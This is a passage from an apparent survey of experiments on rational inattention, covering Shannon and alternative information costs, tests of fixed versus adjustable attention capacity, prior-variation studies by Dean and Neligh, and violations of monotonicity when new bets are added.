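In the real data too, having fewer answers shifts the best fits towards the Shannon model. Dewan and Neligh repeated the whole analysis separately on the odd and even rewards, which left 50 answers per subject in each half. A Tsallis cost with *q* different from 1 fitted seven subjects best in the full data, but only one in each half. Of the 19 subjects who were responsive in both halves, only 11 had the same best-fitting cost in both. Some people may have changed how they approached the task, but 50 answers are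 also too few to tell similar curves apart.

### Why the Shannon model does better here

These results seem to conflict with the ball task, where Dean and Neligh found that the Shannon model predicted too strong a response to the reward. Part of the explanation is that the two studies report shares of different groups. The figure of 19 out of 42 excludes everyone who did not respond to the reward or failed NIAS or NIAC. Those 19 are 23 per cent of all 81 subjects. By this measure, the Shannon model did no worse in the ball task, where it was the best fit for 29 per cent of all subjects.

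The pooled dots data also depart from the Shannon model in the same direction as the pooled ball data. With five states, the implied κ is

κ = w / ln(4P/(1 − P)).

On the straight line through the pooled answers, accuracy is about 46 per cent for a reward of 10 points and 70 per cent for 90 points. These accuracies imply a κ of about 8 at the lower reward and 41 at the higher one. Accuracy again rises too slowly with the reward for a single κ to fit both rewards.

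But pooling can produce this pattern even if everyone follows the Shannon model. Suppose half the subjects have a κ of 5 and the other half a κ of 60. Their average accuracy would be 44 per cent at 10 points and 76 per cent at 90, which would imply a κ of 9 at the lower reward and 35 at the higher one. This is close to what the pooled dots data show. Pooling cannot fully explain the ball task results, because when Dean and Neligh tested subjects one by one, many still had accuracy that rose too slowly with the reward.

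The choice of rival models could also matter. The generalised entropy cost that fitted the ball data so well is a Tsallis cost with *q* = 2 − ρ and a different scale. The estimated ρ of 13.41 corresponds to a *q* of −11.41, and Dewan and Neligh considered only positive values of *q*. But a positive *q* of about 27 also makes the slope of the cost 19 times as large at 75 per cent accuracy as at 67 per cent, which is the increase needed to explain the pooled ball data.

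In an appendix, Dewan and Neligh added a cost function from work by Anton Cheremukhin, Anna Popova and Antonella Tutino that can rise quickly. Its marginal cost of information is nearly constant up to some amount and rises beyond it. The version with a very sharp rise fit best for 3 of the 42 subjects, and the version that estimated the sharpness from the data fit best for none. So the Shannon model's success probably isn't due to a lack of competing models with fast-rising costs, although AIC penalises the additional parameters and 100 answers may be too few to overcome the penalty.

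Having five states may also help the Shannon model fit the data. Someone who hardly looks at the dots for small rewards, and counts them for large ones, has a response curve that starts flat and then climbs. The Shannon curve can approximate this with five states, because it is S-shaped, but it fits poorly with two, because it is then steepest at zero reward.

Even a perfect logistic curve would not show that a subject has a Shannon cost, because the response times suggest another way such a curve could arise. For 26 of the 42 responsive subjects, there was statistically significant evidence that the response times had more than one peak, as if these people sometimes answered at a glance and sometimes counted. Dewan and Neligh suggest that some subjects have an uncertain threshold for making the effort, so the chance of counting rises gradually with the reward. Accuracy then rises gradually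 too, even though the subject either counts or doesn't on each trial.

This would contradict the Shannon model, in which a subject never reaches the same guess with two different degrees of confidence. A subject who says "40" is nearly certain after counting but not after a glance. The Shannon model also predicts that all wrong answers are equally likely, but most responsive subjects favoured numbers close to the true one. The curve fitting could not detect either problem because it used only whether each answer was right.

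### Angles

The angle task had the same structure. Each screen showed two crossing lines of random length, and the subject had to say whether the angle between them was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Subjects were right about 44 per cent of the time whatever the reward. The estimated gain in accuracy from raising the reward from 1 point to 100 was about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

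Subjects did learn something, since a blind guess would be right only 20 per cent of the time. The Shannon model can't explain why they learned no more for a larger reward, because an accuracy of 44 per cent implies a κ of about 0.9 at 1 point and 87 at 100 points. A fixed-cost model can explain this if looking at the angle is free and further improvement costs too much. If accuracy really was flat, each additional percentage point must have cost at least one point, or subjects would have improved their accuracy when the reward was 100.

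People can reliably improve their accuracy in the dots task by counting again, but they have no comparable method for judging an angle by eye. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach the limit of their perception even for a small reward, after which trying harder makes no difference. Alternatively, greater accuracy may be possible but take more effort than the usual rewards justify. Both explanations predict a flat curve over the rewards in this experiment, which were worth at most 20 cents a question. If a much larger reward raised accuracy, that would rule out a strict perceptual limit at 44 per cent.

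## A 2025 re-analysis: is attention fixed or adjustable?

Accuracy in the angle task was flat, as we would expect if people had a fixed capacity for perception and always used all of it. Several well-known models assume a fixed capacity in every task. In these models people choose what to attend to, but a larger reward can't make them attend more overall.

Caplin and colleagues devised a test of this whole class of models. They applied it to the data from the ball, equation, polygon, dots and angle tasks in a January 2025 draft, and again in a March 2026 version revised after comments from three referees.

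### What a fixed capacity predicts

In Sims's original version, the capacity is a maximum amount of mutual information, *C*. When there are two equally likely states, the subject can reach any accuracy *P* for which

ln 2 + P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) ≤ C.

If *C* is 0.1, the highest possible accuracy is 72 per cent. Since higher accuracy always earns more, the subject should be right 72 per cent of the time whether the reward is 5 points or 95.

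Another group of models comes from *efficient coding*, the idea that the brain represents the world with limited precision and uses that precision where it helps most. Michael Woodford brought the idea into economics, and others have used it to explain how people take risks and invest. The fixed-capacity version caps the information that a person's way of perceiving could carry under any prior, not only under the actual one. With two equally likely states this makes no difference, and accuracy is again 72 per cent at every reward.

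People with a fixed capacity for attention can still respond to rewards by shifting their attention. In Caplin and Dean's experiment with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, subjects did better on whichever pair paid more. Someone with a fixed capacity could have done this by attending less to the other pair. A guess with a single reward allows no such trade-off within the question, so it is a cleaner test of whether capacity is fixed.

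### No Improving Switches

The test is a condition that Caplin and colleagues call *No Improving (Action or Attention) Switches*, or NIS. Let V(i) be the average reward that the subject actually earned in problem *i*. As before, let G(i,j) be the average reward available in problem *i* with the information revealed in problem *j*, taking the best action each time. NIS requires

V(i) ≥ G(i,j)

for every pair of problems, including the case where *i* and *j* are the same. If capacity is fixed, any information the subject used in problem *j* was also available in problem *i*. The subject should therefore never be able to gain by borrowing it.

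When *i* and *j* are the same problem, the condition is NIAS, because it requires the subject to make the best use of the information in that problem. V(i) then equals G(i,i), so for different problems NIS requires G(i,i) ≥ G(i,j). Adding up these inequalities for any list of problems gives NIAC. NIS allows no gain from switching in any problem, whereas NIAC requires only that the inequality hold for the total, so a gain in one problem is acceptable if switching loses at least as much in another.

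In a guessing task that satisfies NIAS, G(i,j) is wᵢPⱼ. NIS then requires both Pᵢ ≥ Pⱼ and Pⱼ ≥ Pᵢ, so accuracy must be the same at every reward above zero. NIAC requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. The reward size cancels out of the NIS condition, so the NIS test works however subjects value probability points, as long as they prefer more to fewer.

Caplin and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pooled choices from the ball task at 5 and 40 points.

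| | Using the information from 5 points | Using the information from 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the 5-point problem | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Average reward in the 40-point problem | 26.8 | 28.4 |

In the 5-point problem, subjects earned 3.34 points. They would have earned 3.55, or 0.21 more, with the information they used in the 40-point problem, so the data violate NIS. Using the 5-point information in the 40-point problem would have lost them 1.6 points. This loss is greater than the 0.21-point gain, so the data satisfy NIAC.

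If capacity is fixed, the subjects missed 0.21 points, worth about 0.04 cents, that they could have earned without extra effort. If attention is adjustable but takes effort, the extra accuracy would have required effort worth at least 0.21 points to them, so they were right to forgo it.

Caplin and colleagues prove that choices satisfy NIS if and only if some fixed set of information structures can explain them. When choices satisfy NIS, they construct such a set by collecting the information structures revealed in each problem. Choices that violate NIS therefore contradict every fixed-capacity model, including those that measure capacity by something other than mutual information. As with NIAC, the test remains valid even if subjects learned more than their choices reveal.

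### Testing for equal accuracy

Measured accuracies always differ a little by chance, so the researchers use a Wald test to check whether the differences are too large to be due to chance. The test combines the gaps between the measured accuracies, scaled by how much they would vary from sample to sample. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if true accuracy were the same at every reward.

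The test pools subjects' choices, which can produce a false violation in tests of the Shannon model but not here. If every subject had a fixed capacity, each person's accuracy would be constant, and so would the average. A rejection therefore means that at least some subjects adjusted, although we can't infer how many.

A p-value does not measure the size of a violation, so Caplin and colleagues propose two indices:

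- The *Improvability Difference Index* (IDI) is the largest gain available from a switch, as a share of what a perfectly informed subject would earn. It is zero if the data satisfy NIS.
- The *Improvability Efficiency Index* (IEI) is the fraction to which one must shrink the payoffs from switching so that no switch is an improvement. It is 1 if the data satisfy NIS.

In a guessing task that satisfies NIAS, the IDI is the highest accuracy at any reward minus the lowest, and the IEI is the lowest divided by the highest. Because both indices compare the extremes, chance alone will make the IDI somewhat larger than zero.

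### Results

| Task | p-value for NIS | IDI | IEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Equations | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Polygons, difference of 1 (hardest) | below 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Polygons, difference of 2 | below 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Polygons, difference of 3 | below 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Polygons, difference of 6 (easiest) | below 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Dots, $10 prize | below 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
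| Dots, $20 prize | below 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Angles, $10 prize | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Angles, $20 prize | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

(For the balls, the summary table in both versions gives an IDI of 0.17. The formula gives 0.086, which is also the figure in the text. For the angles, the introduction to the first draft gave p-values of 0.45 and 0.72, but its own table already had 0.53 and 0.86, and the revised version uses these throughout.)

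The test rejects a fixed capacity in the ball, polygon and dot tasks. In Sims's terms, the pooled accuracies in the ball task would require more than twice as much capacity at 95 points as at 5.

The effect was largest in the dots task. Because each subject saw each reward only once, Caplin and colleagues grouped the rewards into four bands of 25. Accuracy rose from 48 per cent in the lowest band to 71 per cent in the highest, and the difference between any two bands was significant at the 1 per cent level.

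The polygon results include all 814 subjects, even those who clicked through without looking. Pooled accuracy rose from 63 per cent at 1 point to 69 per cent at 16, then fell to 68 per cent at 32. The raw frequencies fail NIAC because of this drop, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The evidence from the hardest polygons is weaker than the published p-value suggests. Accuracy was 58 per cent at 1 point, 63 per cent at 16 and 59 per cent at 32. A simple chi-squared test on the published accuracies that treats every answer as independent gives a p-value of roughly 0.05 to 0.13, depending on rounding. Even without this group, the results from the dots would be enough to make the case against a fixed capacity.

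The equations can't settle much, because with only two rewards and high accuracy at both, the test had little chance of detecting a change.

### What a rejection rules out

The test treats capacity as a limit on each question. People might instead have a fixed amount of attention for a whole session and save it for the questions that pay most. Their accuracy would then rise with the reward and violate NIS, even if no reward could increase their total attention.

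All three studies varied the reward within a session, so they can't rule out a session-long limit on attention. Caplin and colleagues favour this design because it compares the same people at every reward. An experimenter could look for such a limit by offering different people different rewards and keeping each person's reward the same throughout the session.

Subjects might also see equally well at every reward but answer more carelessly when the reward is small. NIS assumes that people make the best use of what they have learned, so such carelessness would violate it too. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results with the dots, because subjects took more than twice as long at the largest rewards and probably spent much of that extra time looking.

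### Why the angles are different

The same people adjusted their attention in the dots task, so the flat results for angles must have something to do with the task. In the pooled data, accuracy on angles was about 45 per cent in the lowest band of rewards and 44 per cent in the highest, and the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A rise of more than 2 or 3 points is therefore unlikely, whereas accuracy in the dots task rose by 24 points.

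Caplin and colleagues see the angle task as an extreme case of a hard task, where people may reach their perceptual limit even for a small reward. They find some support for this in the polygon task, where raising the reward from 1 point to 32 increased accuracy by about 1 percentage point in the hardest version and by about 6, 7 and 8 percentage points in the successively easier ones.

But difficulty alone can't explain this. At the smallest rewards, subjects found the dots almost as hard as the angles, with accuracies of 48 and 45 per cent. As rewards rose, they improved more on the dots than in any other task. A better explanation, which Caplin and colleagues also mention, is that extra effort doesn't let people check their answer in the angle task.

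The choices can't rule out that subjects could have judged the angles better but did not find it worth the effort. Any data that satisfy NIS also satisfy NIAS and NIAC, so some cost of attention will always explain them too, and a fixed capacity is at best a simpler explanation.

Caplin and colleagues propose changing what people can learn, for example with time limits or added visual noise, and varying the reward separately. If a time limit stopped people from responding to rewards in the dots task, we would know that a fixed capacity can describe people who have no chance to try harder.

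### The same test on an algorithm

The test needs only choices, states and payoffs, so researchers can also apply it to a computer program. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) used it on an algorithm that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained the algorithm on a set of 112,120 images under three scoring rules, which weighted errors on pneumonia cases at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. Training with the lowest weight produced the best score even under the other two rules, so the algorithm failed NIS (p = 0.001), though the scores differed by at most about 0.4 per cent. The algorithm passed NIAS and NIAC, but it satisfied NIAC in only 53 per cent of the resampled data sets. Caplin, Martin and Marx conclude that it behaves as if learning were costly, but this "cost" need not correspond to computing time or any other real resource. In *Misaligned by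 Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trace the NIS failure to the heavier weights, which can reduce the algorithm's incentive to learn.

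## Dean and Neligh: changing the prior probabilities

In the guessing tasks described so far, every state was equally likely and the experimenters varied the reward. Dean and Neligh also ran an experiment in which they kept the reward fixed and varied the prior. This tests whether the information cost depends only on where beliefs start and end, as it does in models with posterior-separable costs.

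### The same posteriors from a different start

A posterior-separable cost is the average of T(posterior) minus T(prior), and T(prior) is the same whatever the subject learns. Each posterior the subject might reach has a fixed value, the expected reward from the best bet at that posterior minus T(posterior). The prior matters only because the posteriors have to average to it.

Suppose that 100 balls include either 47 or 53 red ones, and that a subject whose prior probability of 47 is 0.5 does best with posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. The same posteriors must then be best at a prior of 0.6. If others were better there, a subject starting at 0.5 could first learn just enough to reach 0.6 three-quarters of the time and 0.2 the rest of the time, and then use the better posteriors whenever they reached 0.6. This would beat 0.8 and 0.2 at a prior of 0.5, contradicting the assumption that they are best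 there.

Economists call this property *locally invariant posteriors*. It holds for any function *T*, provided *T* itself does not change with the prior.

If *s* is the share of bets on 47, then at a prior of 0.6 the posteriors average to the prior when 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.6, so *s* is two-thirds. At a prior of 0.85, no mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 averages to the prior. Someone who would have stopped looking at 0.8 has no reason to start at 0.85, so the subject should learn nothing and always bet on 47.

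| Prior of 47 | Share of bets on 47 | Accuracy | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 85% | 85% |

To keep the same posteriors when the prior changes, a subject has to change how they pay attention. A subject who paid attention in the same way whatever the prior, and got the right impression 80 per cent of the time in either state, would end up with different posteriors. If the prior probability of 47 were 0.75, their bets on 47 would be right 92 per cent of the time and their bets on 53 only 57 per cent.

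### The experiment and NIAS

The 54 subjects were students at New York University and Columbia. Dean and Neligh used 47 and 53 red balls, which are easier to tell apart than 49 and 51, so that most subjects would learn something when the two numbers were equally likely. They told subjects the prior probability of 47 red balls, which was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85, and asked 50 questions at each prior. A right answer paid $10 in cash if the computer drew that question for payment. Subjects could only win $10 or nothing, so probability points were unnecessary.

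NIAS requires a bet on 53 to be right at least half the time. If μ is the prior of 47, this means

P(bet 47 | 47 red) ≥ (2μ − 1)/μ + [(1 − μ)/μ] × P(bet 47 | 53 red).

The table shows the pooled choices, with the accuracy of each bet calculated by Bayes' rule.

| Prior of 47 | Bet on 47 when 53 are red | Bet on 47 when 47 are red | Minimum under NIAS | Bets on 47 that were right | Bets on 53 that were right |
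|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 77% | 29% | 73% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 88% | 59% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 87% | 67% |
| 0.85 | 51% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 49% |

(The 2018 working paper and Dean's lecture notes give a minimum of 39 per cent at the prior of 0.6, but their own formula gives 59.)

Subjects did significantly better than the minimum at priors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, and were on the boundary at 0.85. No individual subject significantly violated NIAS at 0.5, but 2 per cent did at each of 0.6 and 0.75, and 11 per cent did at 0.85.

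Dean and Neligh take these results as evidence against strong *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to judge the evidence while ignoring how likely each state was beforehand. But NIAS is a weak test for it, because subjects who ignored the prior completely, and chose as they did when it was even, would still have passed at 0.6 and, narrowly, at 0.75. Better evidence is that subjects bet on 47 more often in both states as its prior rose. Partial neglect remains possible, since at 0.85 the information subjects gathered made them no more accurate than if they had always bet on 47.

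### Who stopped learning

Dean and Neligh set a threshold for each person to test the prediction that some subjects should stop learning. The threshold is the person's revealed posterior after betting on 47 at the even prior. Once the prior exceeds it, the person should never bet on 53.

| Prior of 47 | Subjects who should stop learning | Share of them who never bet on 53 | Subjects who should keep learning | Share of them who never bet on 53 |
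|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 | 35% | 40 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 26 | 27% | 28 | 7% |
| 0.85 | 38 | 29% | 16 | 13% |

The differences all go in the predicted direction, but the groups are small. The percentages correspond to about 5, 7 and 11 people who stopped as predicted, compared with 0, 2 and 2 in the other group. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value below 0.001 at 0.6, about 0.07 at 0.75 and about 0.3 at 0.85.

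About seven in ten of those who should have stopped still bet on 53 at least once. This is a strict test, since one such bet in 50 questions counts as a failure. The thresholds are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, because each is estimated from roughly 25 bets. Among subjects whose threshold was significantly below the prior, the shares who stopped were 33, 46 and 41 per cent. Some screens may also have been unusually easy, leading people to look when they otherwise would not have, so Dean and Neligh regard the success rate as a lower bound.

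Even perfect success would not have been strong evidence for a posterior-separable cost. A person who looks in the same way at every prior and gets the right impression 80 per cent of the time should also always bet on 47 at a prior of 0.85, because 47 is still the likelier number after an impression of 53. This person should switch to always betting on 47 at a prior of 0.8, the same threshold that locally invariant posteriors imply.

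### Whether the posteriors moved

The more distinctive prediction concerns people who keep learning. Dean and Neligh pooled the subjects whose thresholds were significantly above each new prior and compared their posteriors with those at the even prior. Only one of the six comparisons showed a difference at the 10 per cent level, after bets on 53 at the prior of 0.75. One such result in six could easily be due to chance.

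But only 28 subjects qualified for this comparison at 0.6, 10 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.85, so real changes could have been missed. Bets on 47 are also a weak test. For someone who is right 90 per cent of the time at the even prior and never changes how they look, moving the prior to 0.75 raises the accuracy of bets on 47 only to 96 per cent, but lowers the accuracy of bets on 53 to 75 per cent. The one significant difference therefore appeared where a change would be easiest to see.

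The whole group's choices seem to fit the prediction less well. If everyone followed it, only people with thresholds above the prior would still bet on 53. Assuming each person's two bets are about equally reliable, bets on 53 should then have been right more than 75 per cent of the time at a prior of 0.75, and more than 85 per cent at 0.85. They were right 67 per cent of the time at 0.75 and 49 per cent at 0.85.

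In their 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh reported "more support" for posterior-separable costs than for the Shannon model. In the 2018 draft they called the evidence on locally invariant posteriors "more mixed", and Dean told students in 2022 that the property "did okay(ish)". "Mixed" seems right, because the data are compatible with the prediction for some people, but too few people took part in the critical comparisons to confirm it.

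Dean and Neligh fitted cost functions to each person in this experiment. The power cost, which is not posterior-separable, fitted best for 43 per cent of people, the Shannon cost for 35 per cent, generalised entropy for 10 per cent and no learning for 13 per cent. If the power is above 1, the first small amount of information costs almost nothing, so people should keep learning a little at every prior, which could explain why so many did not stop learning. *Information Design Possibility Set* had already described invariant posteriors as a debatable prediction, and suggested avoiding it by making the cost a convex function of the fall in entropy, as the power cost does. Posterior-separable costs also face a challenge when experimenters add options to the guess.

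### Why should the cost depend on beliefs?

NIAC does not restrict behavior in this experiment. It relies on the costs cancelling, but in the general model the same information structure can have different costs at priors of 0.5 and 0.85.

It is not obvious that the cost of information should depend on prior beliefs, since counting 100 balls takes the same work whatever one believed beforehand. In *Experimental Cost of Information*, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021) contrast two views of cost. In statistics, the cost depends on the experiment (the information structure), not on beliefs. In most work on rational inattention, it depends on the posteriors a person ends up with.

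The entropy cost does not fit the statistical view. Under the Shannon model, learning the state for certain costs κ times the entropy of the prior, which is 0.69κ at a prior of 0.5, 0.42κ at 0.85 and 0.06κ at 0.99. If a full count had the same cost at every prior, that cost would have to be zero, because the entropy cost approaches zero as the prior approaches certainty. Denti and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every posterior-separable cost whose function *T* is bounded, unless the cost is always zero. In a footnote to *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2019), Caplin, Dean and Leahy acknowledge that fixing the cost of posteriors makes the cost of a given experiment vary with the prior.

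The dependence makes sense in Sims's original setting, communication. An efficient code gives likely messages short descriptions, so predictable messages take less capacity on average. But in the experiment, the balls are not arranged to make the likelier number quicker to count.

The choice of cost can change an economic prediction. Denti and colleagues discuss a bargaining model by Doron Ravid in which a buyer must study a complicated offer. Under the entropy cost, a buyer who is certain of the offer can check it at no cost, and so can punish the seller for any departure from it. Any price up to the value of the good can then be an equilibrium. If checking always has a cost, a buyer who is certain of the offer won't check it, so the seller can charge more. In every equilibrium, the sale then sometimes fails.

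### Looking in stages

Bloedel and Zhong (2020) reply in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* that the total cost of information can depend on the prior even if each look costs a fixed amount. People can look in stages and stop when they are sure enough, and how long this takes depends on how sure they were at the start.

Suppose a subject takes many tiny looks, each at the same price, and stops on reaching a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Starting from a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.5 doesn't change when it is worth stopping, but it reduces the average number of looks by about 10 per cent. Starting from 0.75 reduces it by about 66 per cent. The expected cost is posterior-separable, with

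T(γ) = (2γ − 1) ln(γ/(1 − γ)),

multiplied by a constant, where γ is the probability of 47. This subject has locally invariant posteriors although the price of a look never depends on beliefs.

The reply does not justify the entropy cost. Bloedel and Zhong prove that looks with a fixed price can produce a posterior-separable cost only when there are exactly two states, and that the cost must then have the form above. Denti and colleagues show that looking in stages can produce the entropy cost only if the price of a look changes with the subject's current beliefs. In a later version, Bloedel and Zhong (2025) still use learning in stages to justify posterior-separable costs, and propose two new cost functions to balance the competing requirements.

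### Data that could separate the two ideas

Dean and Neligh's design probably could not have distinguished the entropy cost from a similar cost that ignores the prior. Denti and colleagues construct such a cost by calculating mutual information as if the states were always equally likely. For the subject with posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 at the even prior, this cost gives posteriors of 0.79 and 0.19 at a prior of 0.6, and of 0.77 and 0.18 at a prior of 0.75. Learning stops at a prior of about 0.77, compared with 0.8 under the entropy cost. An experiment with 54 subjects is unlikely to detect such small differences.

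Changing the rewards along with the prior would give a much clearer test. Suppose that in the first problem the two states are equally likely and a right bet pays 10 points in either. In the second, the prior probability of 47 red balls is 0.8, and a right bet pays 6.25 points on 47 and 25 points on 53. Probability times reward is 5 points for each state in both problems, so any given way of looking and betting earns the same average reward in both. If the cost of looking does not depend on the prior, a subject who was right 80 per cent of the time in each state of the first problem should do equally well in the second. Under the Shannon model, the same subject should be right 84 per cent of the time in the second problem when 47 balls are red and 94 per cent when 53 are.

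Response times would help test whether people look in stages. If people take equally costly looks until they are sure enough, those whose posteriors stay the same should answer sooner on average as the prior moves towards one of those posteriors.

NIAC also becomes testable again if the cost of information doesn't depend on the prior, because the costs cancel. Based on the published frequencies, subjects would earn a total of $31.91 by making the best bets with the information they used at the four priors, and at most $31.85 if that information were reassigned between priors. The pooled choices therefore pass, but the margin is small enough to be a rounding error.

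### Did subjects take in the priors?

All these tests assume that subjects believed the probabilities they were told and kept them in mind. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that some subjects may not have been fully aware of the changes. The shift in pooled choices shows that at least some subjects responded to the changes, but it doesn't show that any of them used exactly the 0.75 probability they were told.

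Someone who follows the theory can appear to violate it if they misjudge the prior. Suppose a subject treats a prior of 0.75 as if it were 0.65, and stops looking when they think the probability of 47 is 0.8 or 0.2. The true probabilities at those points are about 0.87 and 0.29, so their bets on 47 will be right more often than they expect, and their bets on 53 less often. The pooled choices shifted in this way as the prior rose, so subjects may have kept what they believed were the same posteriors while giving the prior too little weight.

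*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* provides separate evidence that people respond to priors. When the experimenters promised subjects free information later, the subjects acquired more information themselves if the prior was uneven and less if it was even. This shows that the prior affected how much people chose to learn, but it doesn't show how accurately they understood the prior.

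Dean and Neligh suggest measuring prior beliefs instead of assuming them. One way would be to let subjects choose, before the screen appears, between winning $10 if the number of red balls is 47 and a known chance of winning $10. The chance at which a subject switches between the two would reveal their actual prior, which the researcher could then use to recalculate their posteriors.

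## Adding options to the guess

An experimenter can also change the options while keeping the states and the prior the same. In Caplin and Dean's experiment with dollar payoffs, subjects chose an old option more often after a new bet was added, because the new bet gave them a reason to look at the balls. Matějka and McKay show that rational inattention can produce this effect, which some other theories of choice rule out.

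Suppose 49 and 51 red balls are equally likely. A subject can take a sure 50 points or make a small bet on 51, which pays 55 points if it is right and 40 if it is wrong. Knowing the number of red balls would raise the average payoff from 50 to 52.5, a gain of 2.5 points. Now add a large bet on 49 that pays 100 points or nothing. Someone who knew the number would earn 100 half the time and 55 the other half, or 77.5 on average, so the same knowledge is now worth 27.5 points.

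Under the Shannon model with κ at 20 points, the subject ignores the balls in the first problem and always takes the sure 50. Once the large bet is available, the subject makes the small bet 94 per cent of the time when there are 51 red balls and 5 per cent when there are 49.

### Models in which this cannot happen

*Monotonicity* is the property that adding options never makes an old option more likely to be chosen in any state. If the list B contains everything on the list A and more, then for every option *a* on A and every state θ,

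P(a|θ) from A ≥ P(a|θ) from B.

Two well-known accounts of why choices vary imply monotonicity. In *random utility* models, a person's utility function varies randomly from one occasion to the next. With any given utility function, an original option that is best on the longer list was also best on the shorter one, so adding an option cannot make any of the original options more likely to be chosen.

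In *signal detection theory*, choices vary because perception is noisy, and the quality of the signal doesn't depend on the options. After any particular signal, a person given a new option either switches to it or keeps their old choice.

Dean and Neligh point out that a subject who follows signal detection theory also satisfies NIAS and NIAC, so passing those tests is no evidence that people adjust their attention, but violating monotonicity is.

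### The small bet and the large bet

Dean and Neligh tested monotonicity with probability points, using 28 subjects at Columbia University. Each subject answered one block of 75 questions with the large bet available and another block of 75 without it, with the order of the blocks randomized. The prize was $20 and only one of the 150 questions counted, so a point on any question was worth about an eighth of a cent on average.

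The small bet had four versions, with seven subjects each. The sure option always paid 50 points, and the large bet always paid 100 or nothing.

| Small bet pays if 49 / 51 are red | Chosen when 51 are red: without → with the large bet | p-value | Chosen when 49 are red: without → with the large bet | Subjects with a significant violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 55 | 50.6% → 59.8% | 0.54 | 2.9% → 6.8% | 2 of 7 |
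| 40 / 52 | 21.1% → 63.1% | 0.05 | 5.7% → 14.7% | 3 of 7 |
| 30 / 55 | 21.4% → 46.6% | 0.06 | 9.5% → 5.0% | 2 of 7 |
| 30 / 52 | 19.9% → 51.7% | 0.02 | 1.1% → 0.8% | 4 of 7 |
| All | 28.3% → 55.6% | below 0.01 | 4.8% → 6.6% | 11 of 28 |

Overall, adding the large bet nearly doubled how often subjects made the small bet when it was the right choice, but hardly changed how often they made it when it was the wrong one (p = 0.52). A change in taste, such as a greater liking for bets, should have raised both figures. A preference for compromise wouldn't explain the result either, because the option between the two extremes is the sure 50.

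The single rows deserve little weight because each covers only seven people. The combined result is much more secure. Dean and Neligh found significant violations in 11 of the 28 people (39 per cent), and chance alone would produce only one or two. The other 17 don't contradict rational inattention, since someone who looks carefully with or without the large bet, or who never looks, will also satisfy monotonicity.

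Dean and Neligh report that the choices broadly satisfy NIAS and NIAC, although the table shows some small lapses. For instance, when the small bet pays 30 or 55, it beats the sure 50 only if 51 red balls are at least 80 per cent likely. Without the large bet, subjects who made this small bet were right 69 per cent of the time. The mistake cost them about 0.4 points a question, or a twentieth of a cent.

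These results rule out a fixed signal, but not a fixed capacity that people can put to different uses. A person limited to 0.13 units of mutual information can reach 75 per cent accuracy in an even guess. In the first version of the experiment, this person should make the small bet on about 48 per cent of the screens with 51 red balls when the large bet is not offered, and on about 71 per cent when it is. Without the large bet, they use their capacity to avoid making the small bet by mistake. Adding the large bet makes both kinds of mistake expensive, so they should also make the small bet on 21 per cent of the screens with 49 red balls, up from 5 per cent.

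The subjects did not do this. Their wrong small bets hardly increased, and the mutual information between the balls and the small bet rose from about 0.05 to 0.15 in the pooled choices. This suggests that they learned more in total, as the experiments with varying rewards also indicate. However, pooling can understate how much individuals learned without the large bet.

### A guess with a safe option

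Adding a safe option to the pure guessing task gives a sharper test of the cost function. The subject can either bet on one of *n* equally likely states, which pays *w* if the bet is right, or take a safe payoff *c* that is the same in every state. Investors face a similar choice between risky assets and a bond.

The Shannon model predicts that the subject's behaviour depends on whether *c* is above or below a threshold:

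ĉ = κ ln[(1/n) exp(w/κ) + (n − 1)/n].

If *c* is above ĉ, the subject takes the safe payoff without learning anything. If *c* is below ĉ, the subject learns, always bets, and never uses the safe option. With two states, a reward of 100 points and κ at 50,

ĉ = 50 × ln[(7.39 + 1)/2] = 50 × 1.434 ≈ 72.

The threshold equals the value of the guessing task without the safe option. A subject with this κ guesses correctly 88 per cent of the time and earns 88.1 points on average. Subtracting the information cost of 16.4 points leaves 71.7.

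So a subject should study the balls and bet every time if the safe payoff is 71 points, but never look at them if it is 73. Studying the balls and then taking the safe payoff because of remaining uncertainty can be optimal only if that payoff is exactly at the threshold.

### Looking and remaining unsure

Yet this last course of action seems natural. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) develop a family of costs that can allow it. They compare it to a medical test that can come back positive, negative or inconclusive, and a 2025 draft of their paper calls it *inconclusive evidence*.

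It is easy to construct a case in which a sensible person behaves this way. Suppose there is only one way to look at the balls. It costs 10 points, reveals the state on 60 per cent of screens, and reveals nothing on the rest. With a safe payoff of 72, looking and then taking the safe option on the unclear screens earns

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 72 − 10 = 78.8.

Never looking earns 72, and looking but guessing on the unclear screens earns 70. The general model of rational inattention is consistent with this subject's behavior, because it allows the cost of every other information structure to be infinite.

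Posterior-separable costs do have difficulty. In the guessing task, a subject who learns nothing useful ends up where they began, with every state equally likely. Under a posterior-separable cost, ending at the prior adds nothing to the cost. Suppose that the subject in the Shannon example ends up ready to bet on a share *q* of screens and back at the prior on the rest. The net payoff is then

71.7*q* + *c*(1 − *q*).

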